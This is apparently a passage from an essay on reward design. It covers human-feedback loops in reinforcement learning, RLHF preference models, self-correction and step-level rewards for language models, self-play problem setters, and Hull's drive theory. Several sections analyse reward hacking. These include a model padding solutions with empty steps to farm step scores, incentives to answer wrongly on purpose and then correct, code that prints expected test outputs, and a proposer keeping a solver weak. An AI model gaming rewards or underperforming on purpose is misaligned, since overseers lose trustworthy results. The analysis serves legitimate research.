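An agent with γ = 0 takes whichever action it expects to please the trainer most at that moment. It gives no weight to later praise, so the prospect of that praise cannot draw it into a loop. Earlier projects had already used unusually low discount factors for human reward, often between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone's results explain why that worked.

The disadvantage is that a short-sighted agent has to learn the right action everywhere, since it cannot work backwards from a goal. Knox and Stone showed this with agents that had already learned to reach the water reliably in the restarting grid task. When they blocked the usual route two squares short of the water, 9 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way. Only 1 of the 14 with γ = 0.9 did, and none with a lower γ.

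Restarting the task makes far-sighted learning possible because finishing no longer ends the agent's chance to earn reward. Suppose the correct 19-move route earns 1 per move, a circuit earns 0.5 per move on average, and γ is 0.99. If the task ends at the goal, the route is worth about 17.4 and the circuit 50. If the agent returns to the start and can earn the praise again, following the route forever is worth 100. The trainer then only has to make the correct route earn more per move than any circuit. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move no longer affects the comparison, so a generous trainer does no harm. The comparison is the same as the one between lingering and finishing, except that the agent gets another turn instead of a reward for finishing.

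The restarts stopped working well when the agent could no longer plan over the whole maze. In the third experiment, the agent recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which would be impossible in a large task. In the fourth experiment, the agent mostly updated the values of squares it could soon reach, as many learning methods do. With restarts, the agent in the third experiment first reached the water after 93 moves on average, and the agent in the fourth took 272. The agent in the fourth experiment did not do significantly better with restarts than when the task ended at the goal.

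Knox and Stone suspect that generous praise is again responsible. Praise raises the values of nearby squares above their starting value of zero, so the agent stays among them, much as the cleaning machine kept waiting on the dirty floor. The trainer can't correct this by praising the squares near the water, because the agent never goes there. Giving unvisited squares higher starting values might help, but an agent that explored the whole maze would seem to ignore its trainer.

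Giving only negative reward would ensure that no circuit yields a positive total, but Knox and Stone rejected this approach because it works only if every way of ending the task is a success. Their sixth experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water, and an agent under constant punishment would do best to jump in, like the robot arm that could limit its negative reward by knocking its target off the table. In the version without restarts, the agent that planned locally outperformed the full planner. Knox and Stone suggest that the local planner was less likely to find the positive circuits that the trainers had left.

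### Reward or comment

These results suggest two ways to interpret human feedback. The first is that praise is a reward the learner should collect. A trainer who expects this has to make sure that no loop earns a positive total reward, and should cut the praise or increase the punishment as soon as the learner starts going in circles. The second is that praise is a comment on whether the last move was correct. Loops with a positive total are then harmless by-products, because the learner has already learned which moves were right and has no reason to repeat the loop.

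Ho and colleagues write the second kind of learning as an inference about the trainer's target policy π*. After a history h of states s, actions a and feedback f, the learner's belief is

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Suppose trainers praise a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If a learner is undecided between right and left at some tile and is praised for going right, it now considers right nine times as likely as left to be correct. A second praise makes it 81 times as likely. Further laps of a loop only strengthen the learner's belief that right is correct at that tile. At the tile next to the house, the learner reasons the same way and goes through the door.

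A short-sighted agent makes much the same choices, because it also picks the action with the best expected feedback in the current state. So Knox and Stone's first fix works by treating reward as a comment, although their agents don't infer what the trainer wants.

The loops are good evidence that people do not design feedback for reward maximisers, but weaker evidence that they intend it as a comment. A trainer could mean praise as an incentive and fail to add it up over six moves. The 2019 paper notes that researchers who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. Two findings count against miscalculation alone: many trainers gave feedback that formed a loop they themselves judged attractive to a dog, and trainers who watched a learner exploit their praise did not withdraw it. Trainers who judged each move separately could still have produced both results.

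The experiments also don't establish how real dogs and children interpret praise, because all the pupils were virtual. Real dogs and children can learn to maximise rewards, but ordinary training often succeeds, and Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that dogs and children may also interpret feedback as communication. They leave for future research the question of whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit.

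### The constant that comparisons leave out

Trainers of modern systems often give no rewards at all. They look at two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and a program fits a reward function to many such choices. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard model, the probability that a person prefers the first clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards:

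P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the totals.

If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the result of this formula. Suppose the right reward for a walking robot is −1 for each step on dry floor and −3 for each step in mud, until it reaches its goal. A ten-step clip on dry floor totals −10, and one with two steps in mud totals −14. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 10 and 6. The difference is 4 in both cases, so the two reward functions fit the choices equally well. But the original reward favours reaching the goal as quickly as possible, while the altered one rewards the robot for walking around on dry floor and never arriving.

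Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the constant has no effect if every run has the same length. Many researchers fix the length of their tasks, and Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly because variable lengths gave poor results. Their alternative is to let clips continue after the task ends, with the reward fixed at zero for every empty step.

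The example shows why this helps. Suppose the robot reaches its goal on the fourth step of a ten-step clip, and the remaining six steps are empty. The clip totals −4 under the original reward, more than the −10 for ten steps on dry floor, but 4 under the altered reward, less than the 10 for those same ten steps. A person who prefers the clip in which the robot arrives therefore gives evidence against the added constant.

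In tests on 30 small grid worlds, the repair moved the learned rewards closer to the correct level, and closer still with more data, but not all the way.

### When people judge the choice

The standard model also assumes that people compare clips by the reward in them. Knox and colleagues argue that people more often judge how good the choices were. For example, if a robot loses 1 per step, a clip of it taking two steps towards its goal and a clip of it taking two steps away both total −2, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

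This preference reflects the advantage of an action, which is the best return available if the robot takes that action minus the best return available from its current state. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 because the robot could do no better. A step away has an advantage of −2 because the robot loses one point for the step and another for walking back. If people choose by advantage but a program assumes they choose by reward, the program learns the advantages and treats them as rewards.

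The mistake is harmless when the advantages are exact. A step away and a step back total −2, and no loop can total more than zero, because no action has a positive advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same. The advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping that uses the best possible potential, the true value of each state.

The undetermined constant can make it rewarding to step away from the goal and back. If the program happens to add 1.5 to every advantage, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so each round trip earns 1. The dog trainers who praised correct moves did something similar, because they rated the quality of each choice on a scale where a correct choice earned more than zero.

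Learned advantages also contain errors, so Knox and colleagues tested whether the loop with the highest total advantage could be used to predict the harm from treating advantages as rewards. They generated artificial preferences in 90 small grid worlds and ran 1,080 learning trials. In each trial, one agent took the action with the highest learned advantage, and another treated the advantages as rewards to accumulate. The second agent should never finish if any loop has a positive total, and should always finish if every loop has a negative total. The two agents performed differently in 75 trials, and this method correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

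An agent that always takes the action with the highest advantage does not get caught in loops, and adding the same constant to every advantage does not change its choices. Language-model training usually treats whole replies this way, scoring each one separately and ignoring its effect on later turns of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues say this explains why the method works despite its doubtful assumptions. The explanation would not apply to a system that added up the same scores over a long task.

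### Paying for a state that is only a means

People may also judge a clip by where it leaves the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when a reward function mixes up the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward that the state makes possible. Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
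- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent cannot stay there and returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 in 102 steps, an average of 0.97. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal averages −1, the worst result possible.

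Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1. The agent that keeps moving receives 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 on average, while the agent that stops at the instrumental goal receives 5 at every step. The worst policy therefore has the highest average reward under the mistaken reward. The terminal goal still gives twenty times as much per visit, but the agent can visit it only once in 102 steps.

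The confusion can be much slighter than that. Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation β, between 0 and 1, by mixing the two quantities:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

In this example, if the common state has a value of zero, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97.1 and the terminal goal about 99.0. The values are close because the goals are only one step apart. With β = 0.02, the learned reward of the instrumental goal is 0.96, and moving on is still slightly better, at an average of 0.99. With β = 0.021, which gives value a weight of only 2.1% in the mixture, the learned reward of the instrumental goal rises to 1.06 and the agent stops there. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal.

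They also show how the standard method could produce this mixture. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and judge each by the reward so far plus the value of the state it leads to. With unlimited data, a program built on the assumption that they judge by reward alone learns the value of each state, plus a constant. This is the case β = 1. In the three-state example, the agent then stops at the instrumental goal for almost any M above 1. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value.

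The advantage function also contains value, but value did no harm there because the advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. An agent that stays put therefore gains nothing from the value of its position. When the reward equals the value of a state, the agent receives it again at every step it stays. In the terms used for the vacuum cleaner, this agent preserves the gap by not finishing. It stops one step from the end because the value is high there and staying is easy.

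The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions. The closest evidence from trained agents comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned to play Atari games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes missed when it jumped. Marklund and colleagues attribute those near misses to a different fault, a learned reward for almost catching the suspect.

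Marklund and colleagues also describe an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from choices between therapy transcripts might reward each short abstention, because it usually leads to recovery. A cured patient stops coming, so the system could earn more reward by asking for one-minute abstentions forever. They expect a responsible provider to notice and correct this behaviour. The corrected system might then settle on another intermediate step that the learned reward overvalues.

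## Language models rewarded for correcting errors and making progress

A language model that corrects its own answer closes a gap it opened itself. If a correction earns more than a right first answer, the model could gain by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a reward with this property in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, has the model answer each problem twice. Between the two answers, the model reads that there might be an error and that it should correct any it finds. The wording is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to determine whether anything needs fixing.

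Kumar and colleagues added a reward for correcting errors because simpler training produced almost no correction. When they rewarded correctness alone, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it nearly unchanged. On the training problems, that strategy can score as well as real correction.

### A bonus for the second answer

Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ do the same for the second. SCoRe rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second, where α is a positive constant. The total is

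r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

| First answer, second answer | No bonus | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When α exceeds 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, and their appendix lists 10 for both mathematics and programming.

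The bonus is a two-sided gap reward, since changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the reward by as much as the opposite change raises it. But it starts counting only after the first answer, so the model gets no extra penalty if that answer is wrong. The cleaner that chooses the dirtiest room exploits the same omission. Adding αr₁ to the reward for the first answer would remove the incentive to get it wrong, because two right answers would then earn 2 + α and a correction would earn 1 + α.

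The total can be higher after a wrong first answer than after a right one, even if the model never plans a mistake. Before training, when Kumar and colleagues' mathematics model was asked to check its answers, it changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. At those rates and with α = 10, the average total is −1.3 after a right first answer and +1.1 after a wrong one.

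### What the trained models did

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The table gives percentages of all problems before and after training.

| Test | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, after | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
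| HumanEval, before | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, after | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, the accuracy of the model's first answers rose by 7.4 points, so it plainly did not learn to get them wrong on purpose. With α = 10, its test results correspond to an average total reward of 1.7 per problem. A model that got every first answer wrong and kept the same accuracy on the second would have averaged 7.1. The change in accuracy between the first and second answers went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, and 14.4 of those 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, rather than from fixing more errors.

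The HumanEval results are more ambiguous. First answers got slightly worse and the share of problems that went from wrong to right nearly doubled, as would happen if the model were making deliberate mistakes. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall in first-answer accuracy amounts to two of them. The model also got better at repairing another model's faulty programs, with its success rate on a separate test rising from 47.3% to 60.6%. Learning only to plant errors and remove them would not explain that improvement.

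Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each resulting version on MATH. The full method has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds the bonus.

| Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
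| Full method | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| No first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Second stage imitates successful corrections | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

The second row is the best evidence about the bonus. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on the second answer by 1.8 points and left accuracy on the first answer unchanged at 60.0%. There is no such comparison for programming, where first answers had become slightly less accurate.

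### Which answer gets the credit

The reward favoured a mistake followed by a correction, yet the model did not learn to make mistakes. The penalty for drifting from the original model was much too weak to explain this. Its weight in the second stage was 0.01. If the original model gets a problem right 99% of the time, the penalty for always getting it wrong could be as small as 0.01 × ln(100), or about 0.05, while making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it would raise the total reward by 9. The first stage used heavier weights on the first answer, 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, but it had no bonus to exploit.

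A better explanation is that the training never credited the bonus to the first answer. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues state that they used only the immediate reward for each answer, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Training therefore made a first answer more likely when it was right, regardless of what followed. The model was like Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents, which later praise could not draw into a loop.

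By the time the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed. The second answer earns (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁, so the −αr₁ term can make learning steadier or noisier but does not affect which second answer is best. With α = 10, the bonus in effect multiplies the reward for a right second answer by 11. That could explain the small loss on HumanEval without any deliberate error, because one network writes both answers and most of the reward went to improving the second.

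With a discount factor of γ, the return credited to the first answer would be

(1 − αγ)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

Erring first and then correcting earns more reward than answering correctly twice when α is greater than 1/γ. Kumar and colleagues tried a discount factor of 0.8, but with α = 1, which is below the threshold of 1.25. Two right answers were worth 1.8 and a correction 1.6, and the model again learned to leave its first answer alone. That run did not test whether a model would make errors in order to correct them, because doing so earned less reward. With α = 10 and the same discount factor, a correction would have been worth 8.8.

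The reward could also have influenced first answers through the choice of which version of each model to keep. Kumar and colleagues saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, the selection favoured versions whose first answers left more to correct, though the effect on MATH cannot have been large.

### Corrections that only satisfy the checker

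The bonus also makes errors in the answer checker matter more. In the programming tasks used for training, an answer counted as right if it passed a few tests that the model could read in the problem statement. A second program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs would have closed the measured gap and earned the full reward of 11.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. They prove that the reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls, and state when this happens. They also prove that no monitoring program can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record looks the same whether an accepted answer is right or wrong. They propose auditing a sample of accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In an experiment with a language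 model, this reversed a decline in correctness.

Their analysis covers single answers without a correction bonus. A bonus would strengthen the incentive to give wrong answers that get accepted, because replacing a rejected answer with one of these earns the same reward as a real correction. SCoRe's gains on HumanEval, where the model could not see the tests, suggest that the model had learned more than how to pass visible tests.

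### Paying for every step

A solution to a mathematics problem usually takes several steps, and a reward for the final answer doesn't show which ones helped. Developers therefore train a second network, a process reward model, to score each step from 0 to 1 on whether the reasoning so far is correct. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model receives these scores as rewards.

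Gao and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems and tested it on the MATH benchmark. The model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for right answers alone. When they added the score of every step to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes.

The model had learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which did no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution earned 146.42 when a right answer was worth 5, which is less than six empty steps would earn at 0.95 each.

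Empty steps scored well partly because of how Gao and colleagues trained the scoring network. For every step in a set of sample solutions, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from there, and labelled the step correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. An empty step leaves a promising solution as promising as before. The score therefore measures how promising the solution is so far, and the model being trained received it again for each empty step it added, like Marklund and colleagues' agent that stopped one step from its goal.

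This is gap preservation by delay, since each additional step earned something and cost nothing.

Several obvious remedies did not work. Dividing the reward by the number of steps, or subtracting a constant for each step, could still make a solution with repeated sentences score higher than the original. Rescaling the scores to a standard range looked successful at first, with 29.7% accuracy after two passes, but accuracy fell sharply from the third pass, to 12.4% by the fifth. A designer who stopped after the second pass would have seen little wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid agents also did better early in training.

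### Paying for the difference between scores

Gao and colleagues found two repairs that did work. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(score − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing and poor steps incur a penalty, so padding cannot add to the total.

The second repair, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns only the reward for a right answer, and the step before it keeps its whole score. For a solution with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ before the final step, the rewards add up to

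(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ = s₁.

The intermediate scores cancel like the terms in potential-based shaping, so the total is s₁ no matter how many extra steps there are.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, so unlike a reward for progress, it is negative when scores rise. Learning depends on the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, which equals that step's own score plus the reward for a right answer. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score once and no credit for later scores. SCoRe achieved the same effect by setting the discount factor to 0.

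In an invented example, a solution starts with an estimated 0.3 chance of success. Three steps raise the estimate to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a final step gives the answer. The padded version adds ten empty steps before the answer, which leave the estimate at 0.9. The table compares the rewards, leaving out the final step and the reward for a right answer.

| Reward for each step | Original solution | With ten empty steps |
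|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Clip, with η = 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after the step minus score before it | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the raw score gives the model a reason to add the empty steps. Delta can still favour an easy step that scores 0.95 over a useful one that scores 0.90, but only by 0.05, and the model loses 5 if the easy step keeps it from reaching the right answer.

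Either repair made training stable. With both, the small model reached 31.4% on MATH, compared with 30.6% when it was rewarded only for right answers. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models. Four improved by less than 0.7 points, and one got slightly worse. The repairs stopped the step rewards from doing damage, but the step rewards then added little.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, made step rewards more effective by rewarding progress. They have another model, called the prover, try to finish the solution before and after each step, and the step's reward is the change in the prover's success rate. A step that lowers this rate loses as much reward as a later repair gains, so making a mistake and fixing it brings no net reward. The training also credits each change only to the step that caused it, so a model gets no credit at the time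 of an error for repairing it later.

The prover has to be a different model from the one in training. If a model's own success rate supplied the progress reward, training would update it in the same direction as a reward for right answers alone. A prover that nearly always succeeds is no use either, because no step changes its chances much, and the same goes for one that nearly always fails. Setlur and colleagues often used a prover that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover's success rate is

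1 − (1 − q)^K.

Suppose a step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2. With four attempts, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step earns about 0.25. With 32 attempts it rises from 0.97 to nearly 1, and the same step earns 0.03.

Models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters both ended up more than 7 points more accurate with the progress reward than with a reward for right answers alone. The smaller model also learned about six times faster with the progress reward. Setlur and colleagues' gains were much larger than Gao and colleagues', but the two papers used different starting models and different scorers, so comparing them doesn't establish why.

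Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with the prover's success rate after it, without subtracting the rate before it. The model then began its answer to every question with the heading "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a problem doesn't lower the prover's chances, so the step earned a positive reward. In the printed examples, the model then fit the whole solution into a line or two, and at least two of the four answers are wrong.

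This failure has a different cause from the padding. Gao and colleagues' model could always earn more by adding steps. For Setlur and colleagues' model, a proper solution would have earned more than the rephrasing, but in several runs training got stuck before finding one. In theory, subtracting the prover's earlier success rate doesn't change which step is best, because that rate is the same for every possible next step. But a learner samples only a few steps at a time, so without the subtraction, any step taken from a good position looks worth repeating.

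Length alone is weak evidence of padding. In a 2025 experiment that rewarded correct final answers but not intermediate steps, models still wrote longer solutions as training went on. The increase was greatest on problems that called for trial and error.

### Models that set their own problems

That experiment comes from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model on problems that the model wrote itself. As the proposer, the model writes a short computer program and an input for it. As the solver, it has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the system needs no problems written by people.

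The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate p over several attempts at the problem:

- 0 if p is 0 or 1,
- 1 − p otherwise.

An impossible problem earns nothing and so does a trivial one. Among the rest, the proposer earns most when the solver rarely succeeds.

Because the system estimates p from a limited number of attempts, the proposer should not aim for problems that are almost impossible. With n attempts, a problem that the solver gets right with probability p earns on average

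(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The second term allows for the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, an illustrative number, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, for a problem that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. The average is 0.50 for a problem that the solver gets right half the time.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two models, a challenger that writes the questions and a solver that answers them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, a later paper that builds on this system, gives the challenger's reward as

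1 − 2|m − ½|,

where m is the probability of the solver's most common answer. The reward is highest when that answer comes up half the time. If it comes up 90% of the time, the challenger earns only 0.2. The formula never consults a correct answer, so it measures how consistent the solver is and not how often it is right.

Both formulas give a reward for the existence of a gap that is neither too small nor too large, not for closing it. In this they resemble the prediction-error rewards that led an agent to stop in front of a screen of random images.

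### Whether the proposer gains from a weak solver

On any given problem, the proposer earns more with a weaker solver, up to a point. A problem that the solver gets right 90% of the time earns the Absolute Zero proposer about 0.1. If the solver succeeded only 30% of the time, the same problem would earn about 0.64 when the solver makes eight attempts. But a proposer can usually write harder problems for a stronger solver, so it gains from the solver's weakness only when it cannot write problems that are hard enough.

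In Absolute Zero, the same model proposes problems and solves them, so it could in principle fail as solver to earn more reward as proposer, but the rewards discourage this. A wrong answer in the proper format gives the solver a reward of −0.5. If the model deliberately cut its success on a mastered problem from 100% to 25%, its average reward as solver would fall from 1 to about −0.13, a loss of 1.13. Its reward as proposer would rise by only 0.65, so the model would be worse off if the two roles were weighted equally.

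The training also keeps the two rewards separate. Zhao and colleagues compare each proposal with other proposals of the same type, and each answer with other answers of the same type, so a failed answer gets no credit for the reward it brings the proposer. A proposal gets credit for the solver's current difficulty with that problem, but not for leaving the solver weak in the future. Training one model for both roles does not teach it to neglect a skill in order to relearn it, as long as the training credits each role only with its own immediate reward.

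R-Zero alternates between training the challenger and training the solver. The solver stays fixed while the challenger learns, so the challenger can look for the solver's weak points but cannot gain reward by preserving them.

Even a proposer that does no planning can keep earning reward from problems the solver never learns to solve. Suppose a program puts a number through thousands of rounds of arithmetic, too many for the solver to follow, and then returns 1, 2, 3 or 4. The solver can only guess and is right a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, this problem earns the Absolute Zero proposer 0.65 on average, almost the highest average possible, however long the solver practises. Zhao and colleagues exclude programs that give different outputs on repeated runs, but that rule doesn't exclude this program, which always gives the same output for the same input. R-Zero's formula has a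 similar weakness for yes-or-no questions that the solver answers at random.

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as a measure of how much the solver can learn from a problem, but they calculate it only from the solver's current success rate. The proposer gets the same reward for any two problems that the solver gets right half the time, even if practice would help with one and the other depends on luck. A reward for learning progress, like the one Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner gave their robot, would differ between the two problems, but the system would have to train the solver on each problem and test it again before calculating the reward.

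Later work has criticised R-Zero's reward on similar grounds. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) trains a model that works with images and software tools, and objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool or teaching the solver to use one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the question writer when several solvers disagree. This makes the reward less dependent on the quirks of one solver, but solvers will also disagree when they are all guessing.

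The published results give no sign that solvers stayed weak. In Absolute Zero, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were still improving after 200 training steps on tests similar to their training problems, while a model with 3 billion levelled off. On other tests of programming and mathematics, the 3-billion model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model 10.2 and the 14-billion model 13.2. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds of R-Zero, one solver had gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning and another 3.65.

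Rising scores rule out a solver that fails on everything, but they do not show whether solving some of the proposer's problems came to depend on luck. A solver can improve on the useful problems while the proposer collects reward for useless ones. The 3-billion-parameter model might have plateaued because of such problems, or because small models are limited.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the proposer's reward had only a modest influence. They trained only the solver, while an untrained proposer wrote problems on request with no reward for their difficulty. The average score on programming and mathematics rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came without giving the proposer any incentive to find problems that the solver gets wrong.

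## Hunger, thirst and relief in animals and people

Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, from the fourth century BC, contains an early argument for keeping a gap open. Socrates describes two men who own jars of wine, honey and milk. One has sound jars and can rest once he has filled them, while the other has leaky jars and must refill them day and night. Callicles, his opponent in the dialogue, prefers the leaky jars. He says that a man whose jars are full no longer feels pleasure and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life needs as much as possible flowing in. Socrates replies that a large inflow requires large holes.

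Callicles in effect proposes a one-sided gap reward, because he counts what flows into the jar and ignores what leaks out. Socrates later points out that thirst is painful and that the pleasure of drinking ends when the thirst does. A man who weighs that pain against the pleasure has much less reason to want a leaky jar.

### Hull's theory and the animal that starves itself

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull explained learning in terms of satisfying needs. A bodily deficit, such as a shortage of food, produces a drive, which rouses the animal to act. According to EBSCO's reference article on drives, reducing the drive is also what reinforces behaviour, so an animal without drives would learn nothing.

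If relief from hunger is the reward, and greater hunger allows greater relief, why doesn't an animal starve itself to enjoy eating more?

Part of the answer is that hunger is unpleasant. Dewey, in an introductory psychology textbook, describes Hull's drive as an uncomfortable state that the animal tries to eliminate, so an animal that starved itself would suffer to get its later pleasure. If every rise in drive is penalized as much as an equal fall is rewarded, fasting never produces a net gain, but an animal that got hungry without penalty could gain by it, as the earlier example of unpenalized depletion showed.

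In Hull's theory, animals also learn without planning. Drive reduction strengthens whatever the animal did just before it. A rat that ignores food in the morning and eats in the evening gets its relief right after eating, so it learns to eat, and its refusal hours earlier gets little credit. Likewise, Kumar and colleagues' language model kept giving right first answers because its training never credited an early mistake with the later bonus for correcting it.

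### Experiments that separated the reward from the need

Hull's critics looked for rewards that reduce no need. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to get saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. The rats went on responding to saccharin even though no nourishment followed. This counts against the possible defense of Hull that sweetness had acquired its value from earlier meals that did provide energy, because an acquired reward should lose its power when no nourishment follows.

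Later evidence partly supports the defender. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* that sweetness alone made animals prefer a solution and drink more of it, but was a much weaker reinforcer without nutrition. Animals worked harder over time for sucrose, but not for saccharin.

In 1951, Sheffield and two colleagues tested a reward that should increase a drive. They let male rats mount a receptive female and separated the pair before ejaculation. The males still learned to run to the female. Sheffield later proposed that reward consists in arousing a drive. Contact with a female aroused the males, and the experiment gave them no reason to value going without one, although his proposal might seem to give animals a reason to seek out needs.

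Feeding by tube tests whether reducing hunger is itself rewarding, because it fills the need without the pleasure of eating. Neal Miller and Marion Kessen (1952) trained hungry rats in a T-shaped maze with milk on one side and saline on the other. Rats that received the milk straight into the stomach learned to choose the milk side, but rats that drank it learned faster. Miller and Kessen concluded that reducing a drive is rewarding, though the faster learning suggests that drinking contributes something more.

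This finding was hard to extend to other tasks. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts that in 1962 two researchers reported that rats would press a bar for liquid food sent to the stomach. Garvin Holman could not repeat the result, and in 1968 he worked out why. The original experiment used refrigerated food, delivered through a tube in the nose, so the rats felt it cool their throats. Holman's rats pressed for cold food but were much less likely to press for warm food or for food that bypassed the throat. The few that did press licked and gnawed the bar as if eating it, and rats with a retractable bar, which left little chance to lick, did not press at all.

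Holman's rats did learn to prefer a flavoured drink that came just before an infusion of eggnog into the stomach. They later chose that flavour about 65% of the time, though the preference faded after 20 minutes. Sclafani's laboratory later produced a preference of 96% in rats that had unlimited food. Those rats may still have been slightly hungry between meals, so the result does not quite rule out a role for need.

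A comparison of sugars is harder for Hull's theory to explain. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a glucose-like substance that gave them no energy, but not one paired with fructose, which did give them energy. Sclafani attributes the difference to a sensor in the intestine that binds to glucose but not to fructose. The reward thus depended on a signal that usually accompanies nourishment rather than on the nourishment itself.

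David McFarland (1969) found a similar separation for water. He trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for a drink, then disconnected it and gave them a yellow key. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight to the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst passed, while the second group never switched. Yet water delivered to the stomach quenched thirst just as well, because when McFarland varied the proportions delivered by the two routes, the birds stopped after the same total amount.

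In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let them press a lever for a brief electric current. Rats with electrodes in certain areas pressed it hundreds of times an hour. The current met no bodily need, so Hull's theory did not obviously explain this behavior.

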